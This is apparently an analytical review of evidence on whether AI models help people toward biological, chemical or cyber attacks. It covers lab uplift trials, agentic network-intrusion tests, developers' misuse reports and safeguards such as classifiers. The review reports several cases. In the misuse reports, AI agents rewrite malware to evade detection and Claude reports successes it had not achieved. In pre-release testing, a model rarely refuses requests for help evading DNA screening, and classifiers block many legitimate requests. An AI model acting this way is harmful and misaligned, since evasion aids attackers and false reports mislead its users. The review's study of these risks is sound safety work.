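| Measuring small volumes (preliminary) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

### What four successes against five can rule out

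One more success in the model group would have made the two rates practically equal. Because the numbers are so small, the interval in the last row is wide. The results are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

From pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and they chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But hardly anyone completed the tasks, and given the internet group's actual rate, the researchers calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

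Odds are successes divided by failures, so the internet group's odds were 5/71, or about 0.07. Doubling them gives 0.14, a success rate of 0.14/1.14, or about 12%. Tripling them gives a success rate of about 17%. If models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12%, the trial would probably have missed it. A trial of this size has the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rate reaches around 20–22%.

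The trial could therefore have detected a very large effect, and it did not find one. Active Site, which ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a fourfold gain like the one on computer-based tasks. The result is less reassuring about smaller effects, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of an attacker's chance of success, which would matter a good deal.

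The secondary results mostly suggest that models helped modestly. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the model group succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of the group without models, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested several tasks, in both the full sample and the regular attenders, without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes one significant result weaker evidence.

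The model group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each one, except for the final step of assembling DNA. Someone who has got further after eight weeks might finish with more time.

Because so few people finished, the team also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with a language model as without one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it should count for less than the measure they had registered. Still, it uses more of the data, and a modest benefit seems most likely.

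The result surprised many people. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. A trial co-author, writing for METR, which tests AI models, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also warns that the trial may have underestimated what models can contribute, because many participants may have been slow to learn to use them well. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model work out what went wrong. However, participants who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

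In other ways the trial was easier than reality. Participants had a stocked, working laboratory, while a real attacker would have to obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention. That probably inflated the success rates of both groups, but the trial did not measure how much a model would help with the steps it left out.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is one explanation for the gap between the models' test scores and the laboratory results. On this view, a model can describe a technique but cannot give beginners the manual skill to perform it or the ability to recognise healthy cells, so they fail however good the advice. Participants' accounts give this some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and as the most helpful resource overall, which suggests that they learned more from watching someone work than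 from reading instructions. During the trial, people in the model group also became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

The pattern of successes fits this explanation less well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and visual judgement, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or a model. Far fewer managed to assemble DNA, which begins with choosing the right materials on a computer.

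Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked more closely at that task. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before starting lab work, participants had to pick the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 and choose a suitable way to join them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having ordered the right ones, but many had also ordered wrong fragments and then used those.

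Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted which fragments and methods people used in their last attempt. Of the 77 participants with models, 33 used the right fragments, and 29 of those also used a method that could work. Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded, which is 16% of all 77. The models had often given wrong advice in the conversations, so poor manual skill cannot explain all of the failures.

The 41% success rate probably overestimates how well the others would have done with better advice. People who chose the right fragments despite poor advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the rest would have failed for some other reason. If all 60 people who ordered materials had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the whole group, compared with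 18% of the internet group. That would be substantial uplift, but it assumes that a better model would have corrected every plan and that everyone was equally capable in the laboratory.

Hands-on work also remains a serious obstacle in the reanalysis, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Bad advice from models cannot explain why the internet group, which had no models, did poorly too. Fourteen of its 76 members succeeded, slightly more than the 12 in the model group. Rodriguez and colleagues' counts cover only the people with models, so they do not show whether the models' advice was worse than what the others found for themselves.

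Part of the disagreement comes from using one term, "tacit knowledge", for skills that differ greatly in how long they take to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also from SecureBio, arrange these skills on a scale. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which many people already have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

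The distinction is useful, but the evidence for how quickly people learn comes largely from students with teachers and well-run laboratories. In the 2025 trial, most novices without teachers learned to grow cells within eight weeks, as Jia and colleagues would expect, but fewer than one in five produced the harmless virus. Outsiders can also hardly check the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills, because a detailed argument for it would be hazardous.

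### Newer models and more experienced users

If wrong advice held people back in 2025, better models should help them more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they had found and handle badly worded questions much better, which addresses two of the problems novices had. These findings are about the models' answers and do not measure how many more people would succeed with them.

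No wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Researchers have tested newer models in other ways. For example, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra attempted a laboratory workflow in simulation. That test measures how much of the work the model can do by itself, with nobody handling real material.

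Automation could also let people run experiments with less manual work and practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. But people built and stocked AutoDNA and stepped in when equipment failed, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, without living cells. The demonstrations therefore do not show that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

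Developers release new models faster than trials can test them. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new leading models while it was under way. Its co-author proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model.

There also seems to be no large public wet-lab trial with experienced biologists. They would be less likely to fail at basic techniques and better able to spot a model's mistakes, so the results for novices are weak evidence about them. According to the post for METR, such a trial would be harder to run because expert teams are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define than success in following an established procedure.

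## Cyberattacks, recorded misuse and developers' safeguards

In a cyberattack, unlike in biology, a model can do much of the work itself. Software that connects it to a command line and a web browser makes it an *agent*, which takes an action, reads the result and tries again. It needs no laboratory, finds out within seconds whether an attempt worked, and can easily repeat a failed step many times. Researchers can therefore build a computer network, give the agent a target and see whether it gets in, instead of relying on a proxy such as WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The main obstacles to an attack are the people who repair flaws, watch for intruders and shut them out.

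### From published flaws to a hardened network

In an early test of this kind, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, 2024) collected 15 published flaws in real open-source software and rebuilt the vulnerable systems in isolation. Attackers can still use such flaws because many organisations are slow to install fixes. Given the published descriptions, an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none.

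The 87% success rate counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time, which is more relevant if a failed attempt would alert the defenders. Without the descriptions, the agent correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but exploited only one. GPT-4 could thus mostly exploit flaws that somebody else had already found and explained. Fang and colleagues put the cost at $8.80 per success, against $25 for a human expert, although the human figure was a rough estimate and they tested no experts.

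By late 2026 the best models no longer needed the descriptions. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a test it ran on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing the network, and did not plant a way in. The models received an objective and a connection to the network, but no login details.

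*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

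The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI tested the models with their safeguards off.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
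- One set of Windows protections was off, and the software lacked repairs issued since September.

The lack of active defenders may matter most. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on separate skills. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For evading detection, the skill that Zero Energy tested least, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

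AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. But for someone with no hacking skill who can get the model without its safeguards, uplift is close to what the model can do alone, because that person could do none of it. A professional group would gain mainly speed and lower costs.

### The same ability in defenders' hands

Defenders can use these models too. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software. Defenders have some advantages over attackers, because they can read their own source code and test it continually, and one repair can protect every user of a program.

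But a repair protects only the people who install it. Announcing a flaw also gives attackers a description of it, and the 2024 experiment had 13 successes with descriptions and only one without. If models find flaws faster than organisations can install repairs, some of the defenders' discoveries will help attackers first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them, the ability defenders need most.

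The Zero Energy result makes it harder to rely on Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assumption that better models would not greatly favour attackers. The result doesn't show how much the balance between attackers and defenders has changed, because nobody was defending the network.

### Recorded cyberattacks

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for a few important decisions. Claude sometimes reported successes it had not achieved, so the attackers had to check its results.

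Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that state groups, criminals and lone individuals worked in the same way. One group, which it links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. In a separate criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing credentials for more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours.

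This is much better evidence of real attacks than anything available in biology, because there are victims and stolen data, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model added. Anthropic says that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but it could not observe the same attackers working without Claude. Both the Russian group and the criminal network had reputations for serious intrusions. Still, the detailed records of agents working at speed make it likely that the model increased the pace and scale of the attacks.

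### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The company withheld the names of countries and institutions and says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

| Research | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Editing of later research documents, and code for the platform the researchers used | Blocked the original grant application |
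| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Venom toxins, for new painkillers and other drugs | A catalogue of toxins and software to design new ones | Largely allowed it |
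| Redesign of several toxins for a national programme | Design work, and progress reports kept deliberately vague | Largely allowed it |

Anthropic said it blocked all the malicious activity it identified (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). In biology, blocking mostly meant closing accounts after Claude had already helped. Even in the chikungunya case, the platform's operator was back within days and began using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

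Anthropic judged its contribution to the bird flu work mainly clerical. It was more concerned about a pattern of scientists at state-linked institutions hiding their identity to use American models. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, put the cases to Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said they don't show what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens are existing public health threats, and military institutes also study diseases to protect their own troops. The secrecy could point to a weapons programme, or to ordinary scientists who want the best tools but live where Anthropic doesn't offer them.

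Koblentz's explanation fits much of the evidence. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Someone judging whether a weapons programme existed would need to look at publications, funding and other intelligence that a developer does not have.

### What misuse reports miss

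A developer can report only the misuse it detects. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations, and users of the chikungunya platform kept reaching Claude through partners with such agreements. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

Developers cannot see how people use open-weight models on their own computers. On cyber tasks, these models trailed the leading closed ones by six to ten months in 2025, and AISI found a narrower gap in tests covering progress up to February 2026. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the larger advances since then. If they keep pace, people will be able to download a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra within about a year and remove its safeguards.

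The reports also lack a comparison group. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean gains in speed, scale and depth, which its investigators estimate from the conversations. An experienced virologist who got a grant application in an hour with the model's help saved time, but she might have written an equally good one on her own in a month.

### How developers decide

To act before misuse is proven, developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) calls its levels High and Critical. Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2.

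| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give people with basic training meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work without people when connected to equipment |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish |
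| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly help attackers such as expert teams to make new weapons capable of far more harm than past catastrophes |

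The year 2021 in OpenAI's definition predates ChatGPT, so it gives the company a fixed baseline without capable chatbots.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each acted as if a model had crossed a risk threshold, without establishing that it had the ability the threshold describes. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help novices. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI used the same reasoning for cybersecurity in August 2026, when it announced that early results for the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra were too strong to rule out the Critical level.

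It is prudent for developers to act when they cannot rule out a risk, but doing so changes what a rating means. A High rating in biology may show only that a model does too well on the earlier tests for them to provide reassurance, and people who read it as a finding of uplift will overestimate the evidence.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the November ratings as Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry. The cyber rating is better supported than the biology rating, because AISI watched the model break into a network and said its results were consistent with that level, while no comparable demonstration exists for biology.

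Anthropic has also become less confident that its models can't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models fell well short of being able to do this, but that it can't say the same of its current ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) goes further, stating that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities available nowhere else. This is a strong claim about marginal risk, but the post does not include the assessments behind it.

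### Classifiers, weaker models and vetted users

Training a model to refuse is one safeguard, and it has improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can keep trying may still succeed, so developers add other safeguards.

A *classifier* is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for hazardous content. When Anthropic's biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, a less capable model. Legitimate users still get an answer, and malicious users get less help, though how much less depends on how capable Opus 5 is. Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application, including its central hypothesis and experimental design.

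Classifiers block many legitimate requests because hazardous ones are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million biology requests are hazardous, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will block 95 hazardous requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Developers can reduce false alarms by narrowing what the classifier flags, but it may then miss more hazardous requests.

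Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, accepting false alarms so that it could release the model sooner. On August 7, 2026, it introduced a more precise classifier, which cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Patients asking about laboratory results, students and doctors benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work. The 85% reduction is therefore a poor measure of how much the new classifier helped these professionals, who lose most from the restriction.

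Vetted access is meant to solve this by checking the user as well as the request. Anthropic is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its strongest class of models, and has enrolled the first participants. The company concluded from the venom and toxin cases that this is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities, since a classifier cannot distinguish a drug designer from a weapons designer who asks the same question. A weakness of vetting is that the people in the five cases were real scientists, some backed by credible institutions.

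### Who checks the judgements

A few companies decide where to draw these lines, with advice from experts they choose. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the companies are therefore making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, head of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for finding the biology cases and making them public, but pointed out that all of this was voluntary.

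Developers can reply that outside testing sometimes changes the product. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, SecureBio tested an early version with the separate classifiers off. The model rarely refused requests for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The model had already refused all of these requests when all its safeguards were on. The review was useful, but SecureBio had less than three weeks between getting access and delivering its final report, and OpenAI still decided whether to release the model.

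Outside evidence is scarcest for chemistry. RAND, OpenAI and Active Site ran their uplift trials on biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates biology and chemistry together, but only biology appears in the headings of the sections on the tests behind that rating. Anthropic's September report has no section on chemical weapons, although some toxins count as both chemical and biological weapons under international law.

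The limited evidence on chemical weapons is more about whether models will help than whether they can. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, in new tests of models operating a computer, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 "knowingly supporting — in small ways" efforts toward chemical weapons. This is a failure of the safeguards, but it does not show that the help would have got anyone closer to a weapon. Developers may have good reason to put biology ahead of chemistry, since a chemical agent cannot spread from person to person as a virus can, but that does not make a joint rating of the two informative about chemistry.

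### What governments require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. A voluntary code of practice lists chemical, biological and cyber misuse among the risks to assess. Inglesby said in September 2026 that no US federal policy required developers to test models for such risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, but lets them set their own thresholds. The federal government has intervened directly at least once, with export controls that made Anthropic keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it has since lifted them, as DIGIT reports. A 2024 US framework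 told buyers with federal research funding to order DNA from suppliers that screen orders, but it did not bind privately funded buyers, so screening of their orders depended on the supplier's own policy. A May 2025 executive order called for the framework to be revised.
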